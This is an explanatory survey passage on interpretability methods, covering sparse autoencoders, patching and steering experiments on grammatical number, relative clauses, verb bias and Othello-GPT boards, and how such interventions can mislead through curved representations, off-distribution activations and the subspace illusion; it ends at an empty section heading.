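A probe finds only what its labels tell it to look for. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into parts without any labels, and researchers then have to work out what the parts stand for. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

z = TopK(W_e h) and ĥ = W_d z.

The matrix W_e turns the activation h into a much longer list of numbers. TopK keeps the k largest, often a few dozen, and sets the others to zero to give z. The matrix W_d then computes an approximation ĥ of the original activation from z, and training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Each position in z is a feature with its own direction in activation space, and its value is the amount of that direction in the activation. Because only a few features are active at a time, many of them have a recognisable meaning.

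Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used this method on the small model Pythia-70M and then on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Their autoencoders for Pythia accounted for most of the variation in its activations, but autoencoders for an untrained copy of Pythia, which can't write English, did about as well. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the model uses the features, so the researchers had to test the features one at a time.

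They began with pairs of sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They compared each feature's values in the plural and singular sentences using Cliff's delta, which is 1 if every plural value is higher than every singular value, −1 if every one is lower, and close to 0 if the two groups overlap heavily. They dropped features with a delta between −0.7 and 0.7. Without ties, a delta of 0.7 means that the plural value is higher in 85 per cent of comparisons.

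This step finds features that differ between singular and plural sentences, whether or not the model uses them. To test whether it does, Solinsky and Pakhomov patched one feature at a time at the subject noun, giving it the value it had in the other sentence of the pair. They measured the effect with a score, B, which combines 367 verb pairs such as "goes" and "go" and reflects how much the model prefers singular verbs. If they had used only "is" and "are", they might have picked up features for the progressive tense ("is going") instead. The score also penalises edits that make the model favour a different verb, or a word that isn't a verb, so it includes something close to Harding's requirement that the output change in an expected way.

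They then calculated a strength for each feature, using the same ratio as the restored share in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, with B as the measure. The strength is 1 if patching the feature has the same effect on the verb as changing the noun, and 0 if it has no effect. Each feature has one strength for making a plural sentence singular and another for the reverse. They kept features with a strength above 0.2 in either direction. For sentences like the one about the park, the next table gives the strongest feature they found in each model's starting word vectors, before any layer has acted on them.

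| Model | Removing it from a plural noun | Inserting it into a singular noun |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.67 |

All three are plural features, with high values on plural nouns and low values on singular ones. The search found almost no singular features. In the starting vectors it found only one, in Llama, with a strength of 0.32 on one type of sentence. Pythia had some outside the starting vectors, but only for the longest sentences in the test. The most important step in Pythia's choice of verb is consistent with this pattern. A feature near the output favours singular verbs by default, and a plural subject suppresses it.

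Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and represent the singular by the absence of that mark. Linguists call such a system privative, and many think the singular is the unmarked number in human languages too. The conclusion is plausible, but the method may contribute to it. An autoencoder that can use only a few features at a time can encode two values with one feature, whose absence stands for the more common value, so a model with two equally strong marks could look as if it had only one.

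Pythia also had more features that distinguished plural nouns than features that affected the verb, and even those that affected the verb overlap. For sentences like the one about the park, eight features in Pythia's starting vectors passed the threshold. Their strengths for making a noun singular add up to 3.53, far more than the 1 that a complete change of noun would produce, so they can't be eight separate contributions. Some differ in meaning. One is highest on words for people and institutions, such as "teachers" and "companies", and another on words for objects, such as "balloons" and "lamps". But many point in similar directions, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several.

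An effect on the verb did not always show that Pythia used a feature, either. One feature reliably made plural verbs more likely when the researchers inserted it at the last token. But in ordinary runs on the same kind of sentence, its value did not depend on whether the main subject was singular or plural, so Pythia could not have been relying on it to make the verb agree. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore also required a feature to take clearly different values in normal operation, depending on the property it is supposed to represent.

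### One axis in six models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found that a single direction is enough to control subject-verb agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Schiffman searched for a direction along which activations vary across prompts and to which the model's preference for plural verbs is sensitive. That preference is the combined score for "are" and "were" minus the combined score for "is" and "was".

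Each test prompt paired the subject with a second noun of the opposite number, as in "The key next to the cabinets". The scores below give the probability that a model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means complete reversal.

| Model | Unedited | Axis flipped | Axis removed | Only the axis kept |
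|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.911 | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.994 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.934 | 0.023 | 0.217 | 0.997 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.921 | 0.021 | 0.244 | 0.975 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.808 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.918 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.886 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.890 | 0.076 | 0.213 | 0.949 |

Flipping the axis had the predicted effect in every model. In the example with the key and the cabinets, it reduced the probability of "is" from 51 to 1 per cent and raised that of "are" from 6 to 75 per cent.

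Removing the axis did more than erase number, since the scores fell well below 0.5, probably because of the second noun. Once the subject's number is gone, what remains of "cabinets" may pull the verb towards the plural. The same pull would explain why the models did better than usual when Schiffman deleted everything except the axis.

A single axis is compatible with a privative description, in which models mark only the plural. Both descriptions have singular and plural nouns in two places on a line, but they differ in where they put zero. Schiffman puts it at the average activation, which lies between the two groups, while the privative description puts it at the singular.

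It is less clear whether the axis represents the number of the subject or of the upcoming verb. In all six models it was most effective late in the network, and in GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2 at the last layer. By then the model may already have converted the subject's number into the verb's. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes this sequence in Pythia-1b, where an attention head in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the verb's position, and individual neurons in the next two layers promote or suppress singular and plural forms. Edits before layer 13 and after layer 15 could both produce "are", but only the earlier edit would change the model's representation of the subject.

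The axis also affects verbs other than the four that define it. Schiffman flipped it while the models wrote freely, pushing just hard enough at each likely verb to reverse the preference. GPT-2 Medium then wrote that "all men is created equal", and Llama wrote that artificial intelligence "have already made great strides", even though "have" was not used in the search.

### The same direction in other languages

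One feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia promotes English plural verbs and also French "sont" and Portuguese "são", both meaning "are". Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this kind of sharing between languages directly. They studied agreement and two other constructions in four models and fifteen languages, although not every language has every construction. For each language, they learned one direction, optimized so that patching along it from the sentence with the other number changed the verb as often as possible. Then they applied the English direction to Italian, the Italian direction to Bulgarian, and so on.

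Directions learned in this way need a strict control, because training can find a direction that changes the output for the wrong reason. Boguraev and colleagues kept the real beginnings of their sentences but paired them with arbitrary target words. The target was "dog" after "The man beside the car" and "run" after "The men beside the car". A direction for number should switch the model from "is" to "are", but not from "dog" to "run". If it also switched "dog" to "run", the patch would be carrying over some general difference between the two sentences or disturbing the model. As a second control, they tried the number directions on pronoun gender and on a type of embedded question.

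In all four models, patches from one language to another had clearly larger effects than either control. The effects were strongest between languages with similar grammar, which suggests that the directions do more than link words to their translations. The test still leaves much of the mechanism unexplained. Arabic, for example, has a dual as well as a singular and a plural. A direction learned from English could work badly in Arabic, but that wouldn't show how the model represents the dual.

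Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared places in the network instead of directions. They prompted models from five families to conjugate verbs in 29 languages, patched the output of one attention head at a time, and mapped which heads restored the right ending. Languages that conjugate their verbs had maps more like each other's than like those of languages that don't, such as Chinese. English was in between, and most resembled the conjugating languages in the third person singular, the only form in which its regular verbs take an ending. The task was explicit conjugation, so the same heads may not have the same role in ordinary sentences.

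### What makes number an easy case

Researchers have the kind of evidence for grammatical number that Harding's criterion of use requires. If they erase the information about number, the model makes agreement errors, and if they reverse it, the model produces the opposite verb form. These results hold for several kinds of model, but they come mostly from short sentences built on a few templates. Hao and Linzen point out that in natural text, word meaning or the wider context might also influence the verb.

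Much of this success depends on features of grammar that other properties don't share. "Key" and "keys" differ in little besides number, so a patch from one to the other carries little else. No two sentences differ only in truth, because making "Paris is in France" false requires changing what it says. If a researcher replaces "France" with "Spain", a patch will carry the new country along with the falsehood.

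The output is also easy to check, because English has pairs of verb forms that differ only in number and a single word is enough to show whether an edit has worked. No pair of words can serve as a similar test for everything a model might treat as true. A model that succeeds at agreement must also be using number somehow, whereas a model could produce many true sentences by repeating common phrases, without any internal state that marks them as true.

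Finally, agreement doesn't depend on the writer's goal. An honest witness and a lying one will both write "the keys are on the table" with a plural verb, even if only one believes the keys are there.

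## Relative clauses, verb preferences and Othello boards: predictions that need a rule

If a researcher changes a subject from plural to singular, the verb should change from "are" to "is", and this prediction needs almost no further information. For most properties, the researcher also needs a rule or scale that links the property to the output, because the same edit may make "is" correct in one sentence and "are" in another, or its effect may depend on how far it moves the activation. In the following experiments, that link comes from English grammar, a measurement of verbs' preferences and the rules of a board game.

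### Inside or outside a relative clause

In "the skater that the officers love is happy", the words "that the officers love" are a relative clause describing the skater. The verb "is" belongs to the main clause, so it agrees with "skater" and not with the closer noun "officers", which is the subject of "love". If a model treated the position of "is" as part of the relative clause, it should prefer "are", which agrees with "officers".

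Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested this in BERT in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They masked the verb and edited the activation at the blank to mark it as inside or outside the relative clause. The predicted effect of the "inside" edit depends on the sentence.

| Sentence | Correct verb | Predicted effect of marking the blank as inside |
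|---|---|---|
| The skater that the officers love ___ happy | is | "are" becomes more likely |
| The officers that the skater loves ___ happy | are | "is" becomes more likely |
| The skater that the officer loves ___ happy | is | No change |
| The officer ___ nice | is | No change |

An edit that only made plural verbs more likely would fail this test, because it would cause errors in the first sentence and prevent them in the second.

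Ravfogel and colleagues found the relevant directions by using iterative nullspace projection on words from inside and outside relative clauses, and kept eight. They put every verb in the training sentences in the past tense, so the directions were unlikely to carry information about agreement. They also used the same words inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

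Each direction wⱼ has a boundary perpendicular to it, with words from inside relative clauses mostly on the positive side and other words mostly on the negative side. The edit splits the activation into the part that lies along the eight directions and a remainder, r, which it leaves alone. It then puts every coordinate on the chosen side:

inside: h̃ = r + α Σⱼ |h·wⱼ| wⱼ

outside: h̃ = r − α Σⱼ |h·wⱼ| wⱼ

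With α = 1, the edit moves a coordinate on the wrong side to its mirror image across the boundary and leaves a coordinate on the right side unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, so a coordinate of −0.5 becomes 2 under the inside edit and −2 under the outside edit. Unlike Hao and Linzen's edit for number, which reverses the existing value, this one produces the chosen value wherever the activation started. Both edits have the weakness of moving activations further from the boundary than they normally are. Other values of α gave similar results, but at α = 8 errors also began to rise in sentences that the edit should not affect.

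Ravfogel and colleagues measured error as the probability of the wrong verb divided by the combined probability of "is" and "are". Before any edit, it averaged 8 per cent in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. When they edited one layer at a time, the inside edit increased error as predicted in layers 5 to 8 of BERT's 12, with the largest increase, 14 percentage points, at layer 7. The outside edit reduced error by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but there were few errors to remove. In sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb before the edit, the outside edit reduced error by up to 16 points.

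The edits did not significantly change the output for sentences without a relative clause, or for those in which both nouns had the same number. Edits in random eight-dimensional subspaces sometimes changed the output slightly, but not in the predicted pattern. A probe could distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside one with more than 90 per cent accuracy at every layer, even those where the edits did not have the predicted effect.

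Even at layer 7, the wrong verb's share reached only about 22 per cent, so BERT still usually favoured the right one. This effect is far weaker than the reversal Hao and Linzen achieved with grammatical number. BERT may have used other information to identify the right subject, or the eight directions may have captured only part of the information it uses. The evidence that BERT uses clause boundaries comes more from the pattern across sentences than from the size of the effect.

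These figures are averages over five types of relative clause, including "that the employee welcomed", the same clause without "that", and passive forms such as "welcomed by the employee". When Ravfogel and colleagues learned the directions from one type and applied them to another, errors changed in the same way but by less. BERT therefore seems to represent clause boundaries partly in a general form and partly in forms specific to each type. The inside edit also worked in some layers of BERT-large and of three smaller versions, but in neither of the smallest version's two layers.

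### A preference that comes in degrees

A word is either inside a relative clause or outside it, but many properties have intermediate values. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form, a preference known as verb bias. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) edited verb bias in three Llama models. They reported detailed results for the 40-layer Llama-2-13B and found no qualitative difference in the other two.

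They first measured the bias of 22 verbs from the model's own probabilities. For each pair of sentences that differed only in form, they computed

preference = P("to" form) / (P("to" form) + P(other form)),

and averaged this over all the pairs with a given verb. A verb with a bias of 1 would always favour the "to" form, and one with a bias of 0 would never do so.

The experiment relied on structural priming, the tendency of people and language models to repeat a sentence structure they have just seen. Zhou and colleagues ran the model on several sentences with the same verb and the same form, and saved the activation at the last sentence's verb. They averaged ten such activations into a steering vector and added it at the verb of a new sentence, without the earlier sentences in the context. From layer 15 onwards, vectors from "to" sentences made the "to" form more likely for every verb tested,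 and vectors from the other form made it less likely. Vectors also pushed the model further towards "to" when they came from verbs that favoured that form.

To edit the bias, they compressed each steering vector to 50 numbers, z, and fitted a readout that predicts the bias from them. For a simple linear readout, ŷ = β₀ + β·z, the smallest change that brings the prediction to a target y* is

z̃ = z + ((y* − ŷ) / ‖β‖²) β.

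If β is (0.3, 0.4), for example, raising the readout from 0.2 to 0.7 takes a change of (0.6, 0.8). Because verb bias has to stay between 0 and 1, Zhou and colleagues did this calculation on a transformed scale. They changed only the five most influential of the 50 numbers, then converted the result back into a steering vector.

One edit replaced each bias b with 1 − b, so a verb at 0.9 moved to 0.1 and one at 0.6 moved only to 0.4. If later layers use the bias, the verbs that originally favoured "to" most should now push the model towards it least. Two other edits set every verb to 1 or every verb to 0, which should remove the differences between verbs. Both predictions held. Across the 22 verbs, the line relating original bias to the model's later preference sloped upwards without an edit and downwards after the reversal, and it was almost flat after the other two edits.

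The reversed slope is good evidence that the model responds to the amount of bias, since an edit with the same effect on every verb would have shifted the line without changing its slope. It isn't evidence that the output changes in exact proportion to the bias. The scale ranks the verbs, but no theory specifies how much the output should change when the bias changes by 0.1, so the prediction is less precise than the prediction that "are" will change to "is".

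There were also only 22 different bias values, so the readout might have learned to recognise individual verbs. Zhou and colleagues checked this by fitting the readout on 21 verbs and predicting the bias of the remaining one. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings reached 0.8 at around layer 10 but was weak up to layer 7. The edits already worked at layer 5, where the direction may have reflected particular verbs more than bias in general.

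A further experiment had a partly negative result. In people, an unexpected combination of verb and form usually produces stronger priming, and earlier work by Zhou and colleagues found the same in language models that read the priming sentences themselves. This would be expected if each sentence corrected the reader's expectations in proportion to how wrong they were. The steering vectors showed the opposite pattern, with a verb that already favoured "to" giving the larger push towards it.

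Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for an error signal in the vectors, defined as

e = b − s,

where s is 1 if the priming sentences had the "to" form and 0 if they had the other. If a verb with a bias of 0.2 appears in the "to" form, e is −0.8, a large error. If the verb's bias is 0.9, e is only −0.1. A readout could recover this quantity for verbs outside its training set, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. Editing it shifted the model's preference in the predicted, graded way from layer 15, though not at layer 10.

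Zhou and colleagues conclude that the steering vectors encode error signals that the model does not use in later production. The later layers respond when researchers change the signal, but the unedited vectors don't produce the stronger priming that an error signal should cause. This is similar to the Pythia feature, which could influence the verb but didn't normally track the subject's number.

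The high correlation is also limited evidence, because s is always 0 or 1 and accounts for much of the variation in e, and a probe could identify the form of the priming sentences almost perfectly from layer 5. The negative result applies to steering vectors taken at the verb. A usable error signal may appear later in the sentence, once the model has read the words that distinguish the two forms.

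### One square on an Othello board

The rules of a board game give much more exact predictions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "C5", without being given the rules or a board. Its most likely next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, predicted an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

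In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The opening position simply illustrates how one square affects the legal moves, although the experiments used later positions. Black has discs on D4 and E5, White has discs on D5 and E4, and it is Black's turn. Suppose the disc on D5 becomes black.

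| Move for Black | Original board | After D5 becomes black |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | Legal, traps D5 | Illegal |
| D6 | Legal, traps D5 | Illegal |
| E3 | Legal, traps E4 | Legal |
| F4 | Legal, traps E4 | Legal |
| F3 | Illegal | Legal, traps E4 between F3 and D5 |

If a model represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, an edit to its representation of D5 should remove two moves from its predictions and add one. In causal abstraction, the rules of Othello are the causal model.

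Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent, but small neural networks used as probes had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. To change a square, they used the same kind of gradient step as Giulianelli and colleagues, adjusting the activation for the latest move until the probe predicted the new colour. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards. After an edit at a single layer, the next layer often restored the original disc, probably from information the edit had not changed.

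Li and colleagues then took the model's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Because there are exactly N legal moves, each illegal move included means a legal one is left out. They tested 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game and 1,000 that could not.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later got similar results by adding a single vector at each layer. The table gives the average number of mistakes per board, judged against the altered board.

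| Change to one square | Method | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colour, possible boards | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| New colour, impossible boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| New colour | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc removed | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.12 means that at most 6 boards in 100 had any mistake. The impossible boards are an especially strong test because no sequence of moves in the training data could have led to them, and the model still predicted the moves that the rules allow.

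The simpler method of Nanda and colleagues depended on changing the labels. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then has the value 1 before Black's moves and −1 before White's, so a linear probe for "black" can't use this coordinate. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for a linear probe for colours.

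This also removed the doubt that the nonlinear probe in the earlier result might have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the model, a possibility that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A linear probe has much less capacity to do so, and the edits are evidence that the model uses the directions the probe found.

The model may not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, a correct list of moves often appeared at an earlier layer than a completely correct board. Late in a game, most of the empty squares may be legal moves, so the model could use a shortcut. But editing the board still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of mistakes from 1.99 to 0.11.

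### Does Othello-GPT have a world model?

Researchers often call the board representation a world model, but they use the term in more than one way. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state of whatever produces the data. Under this definition, a world model doesn't have to be a simulator that predicts what will happen after each possible action.

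*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports the claim in this limited sense. It compares the probes with a baseline that predicts the board without computing any captures. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks captures. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

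In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) repeated the edits and found almost no mistakes, even when they changed several squares at once. However, they tried every combination of edit strengths on each test board, which gave the edits the best chance of working.

Similar edits work in a chess-playing model. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) judged edits by the probability the model gave to legal moves. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for edits based on sparse autoencoders.

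The main dispute is how far the model relies on the board outside its original task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position and trained the model further on a small sample of games with these labels. If the model generalised by board, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that led to the same board. It showed only a weak tendency to do this, and a stronger tendency to group positions by their legal next moves, even when the boards were different.

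This result is consistent with the edits, which test whether the model uses the board to predict moves. A network could compute the board in its middle layers and use it to find the legal moves, and further training could then draw mainly on the list of moves. But the result is evidence against the stronger claim that the model has an understanding of the board that it will apply to any new problem.

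The training data also matters. In a test from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), researchers replaced some of a model's moves with other legal ones. A model trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The successful edits described above were made to models trained on random games, so they are not evidence that the championship model has an equally coherent representation of the board.

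Linear probes can also decode from Othello-GPT whether a move breaks the rules. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained probes to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and to tell apart moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no opposing discs and moves out of turn. They left causal tests to future work. The model may use its representation of the board to choose legal moves without using any separate representation of a broken rule.

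### The same board under different rules

Chawla and colleagues trained models on both ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their discs. Directions learned from ordinary Othello could edit the variant's board almost as well as the variant's own directions could. The model therefore represents the board similarly for both games, but the correct predictions differ. In the earlier example, C5 becomes an illegal move for Black once D5 is black, but it would be legal in the variant because it is next to a black disc.

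To judge an edit in such a model, a researcher has to know both the state of the board and the rules the model is applying. Those rules can depend on an internal state of the model. Chawla and colleagues trained another model on ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move changes the colour of only the outermost two trapped discs. They gave it openings legal in both games and measured the probability it assigned to moves legal in only one. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48 per cent of that probability. Steering a small group of components in layers 4 and 5 could raise this share to 68 per cent or lower it to 1 per cent. Steering a comparable attention head had no effect.

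Even complete knowledge of the rules is sometimes not enough to predict how changing a model's representation should change its output. Li and colleagues trained another version of Othello-GPT on about 140,000 championship games, in which people were trying to win. Its predictions depended on many squares that did not affect whether a move was legal. If a researcher changes a disc in this model's representation, the rules still determine which moves are legal, but predicting which one the model should favour also requires an account of what makes a move good.

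## How an intervention can give a false answer

An edit that should turn "are" into "is" can succeed even though the model doesn't normally use the edited representation (a false positive), or fail even though the model does use it (a false negative). Both errors can happen even when the predicted output is clear, because they depend on how the network responds to being edited.

### Straight edits to curved representations

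Steering moves an activation along a straight line. If the model's own activations follow a curve, the edit may change a second property as well as the intended one. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Shape of Beliefs*, using a task where both properties can be measured in the output. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution, which is defined by its mean and spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Sarfati and colleagues call this inferred distribution the model's belief.

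They collected activations for lists with means from 300 to 700 and the same spread, a standard deviation of 100. The activations lay on a curve. To raise the model's estimate from 300 to 500, they first steered towards the average activation for 700:

h̃ = h + α(x̄₇₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀).

Setting α = 0.5 goes halfway along the straight path. On this path, the spread of the output was far above 100 by the time its mean had reached 500. Steering instead along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for the means in between raised the mean as before, but the spread stayed close to 100.

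Suppose the activations for means of 300, 500 and 700 are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), three points on a semicircle. An edit that moves the activation halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 puts it at (0, 0), one unit away from the activation for 500. If the later layers treat a short vector as an uncertain estimate, the edit has changed the certainty as well as the mean.

The model sometimes produces wide distributions without any edit. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Straight steering may have put the model in a similar state of uncertainty. Whatever the cause, the edit fails the control condition, and a researcher who measured only the mean would have missed the failure.

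Probes identified the mean with 87 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer, so their accuracy would not have revealed the problem. However, a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represented the mean everywhere. Steering along the difference between two probe directions also widened the spread of the output. Gradually changing the direction along the way kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. These methods would be harder to apply to ordinary text, where most properties have no numerical scale from which to trace a curve.

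*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar contrast for questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along the curve gave outputs closer to those the model produces without intervention. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses a measure of this closeness,

E = ∫₀¹ d(γ(t), M) dt,

where γ(t) is the model's output distribution at stage t of the steering path, M is a curve fitted to its natural outputs, and d is the distance between them. A low E means that the outputs remained plausible throughout.

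### Activations outside the normal range

Unlike steering, patching copies values from a real run, but patching only part of an activation can still combine values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

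Grant and colleagues measured this effect for three common methods in Llama-based models: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching along learned directions. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into another. With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

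*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a related theorem. If a steering vector is random and the model has realistic starting weights, the probability that any prompt produces the steered activation is zero. The paper argues that this extends to trained models. The theorem doesn't consider how far the steered activation is from the normal range, so it applies even to a push too small to affect the output. In the model of steering in *Why Steering Works* (2026), the output becomes less reliable as that distance grows.

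An unusual activation is harmless if what is unusual about it doesn't affect the later layers. If their output depends only on whether an entry is positive, for example, an entry of 3 has the same effect as an entry of 1. The danger is that an unusual activation will turn on a part of the network that is inactive for natural ones. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which this happens. It has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and it assigns an activation to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Two natural activations belong to class A and two to class B. The edit adds the difference between the class averages to each class B activation.

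| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0), edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1), edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the predicted answer, class A, but one works only through unit 3, which never responds to a natural activation of either class. A researcher who looked only at the answers would mistake that edit's result for evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

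The effect may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that is added later. The edit that activated unit 3 still gives class A when the context value is 0.5, but at 0.9 it gives class C, which no unedited activation would produce in that context. Testing the edit only at 0.5 would have missed the problem, and nobody can test every context.

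As a remedy, they add a penalty when training the directions used for patching:

½‖h̃ − m‖² − ½ cos(h̃, m).

Here h̃ is the patched activation, m is the average of natural activations that have the property values the patch is meant to produce, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without making the patches less successful. In a small artificial network, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions transferred better to classes outside their training data.

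Grant and colleagues warn that a silent pathway may have switched on even when the distance is smaller. Their example also shows a weakness of using averages as targets. The average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units output zero, so the network doesn't assign it to class A. Similarly, the average of two points on Sarfati and colleagues' curve is usually not on the curve.

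### The subspace illusion

A patch can activate a normally inactive pathway even when researchers have trained the patched direction to produce exactly the right output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It arises when the patched direction combines one that carries information but has no effect on the output with one that could affect the output but normally carries no information.

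Their smallest example is a network with three numbers in its middle layer, which is easy to adapt to the invented model of nouns. As before, the later layers use the entry a to choose the verb. Now add two more entries. The entry c always equals a, but no later layer reads it. The entry d is 0 for every noun, but the later layers would respond if it changed. The score for "are" is

2a + 4d,

which the model converts into a probability as before. For "dogs", a is 1 and the pair (c, d) is (1, 0). For "dog", a is −1 and the pair is (−1, 0). The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from "dog" into "dogs" within the plane of c and d, leaving a alone.

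| Patch | (c, d) afterwards | Score | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| c alone | (−1, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| d alone | (1, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| Both entries | (−1, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| Along the diagonal (1, 1) | (0, −1) | −2 | 12% |

The two nouns differ by (−2, 0) in this plane. The component of that difference along the diagonal is (−1, −1), so the patch moves (1, 0) to (0, −1). The patch uses the difference in c to change d, and the verb switches as predicted. But d is 0 for every noun, so replacing the whole plane leaves d at 0 and has no effect on the verb.

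Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived, John handed a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about which name came first, and that heads in later layers use it to choose the answer. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part. Its 3,072 hidden values feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on later computation.

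They used distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired outputs, to train one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream. The next table shows what percentage of the model's log-odds preference for the right name each patch removed, and how often the answer switched. At 100 per cent, the model has no preference on average.

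| Patch | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that can't affect later layers is removed. The residual-stream direction loses little when the corresponding part is removed, which in this case is the part that doesn't affect three of the heads that choose the name. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because all the information passed forward at a token goes through it. They also recommend checking a direction by more than its effect on the answer.

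### The reply to the subspace illusion

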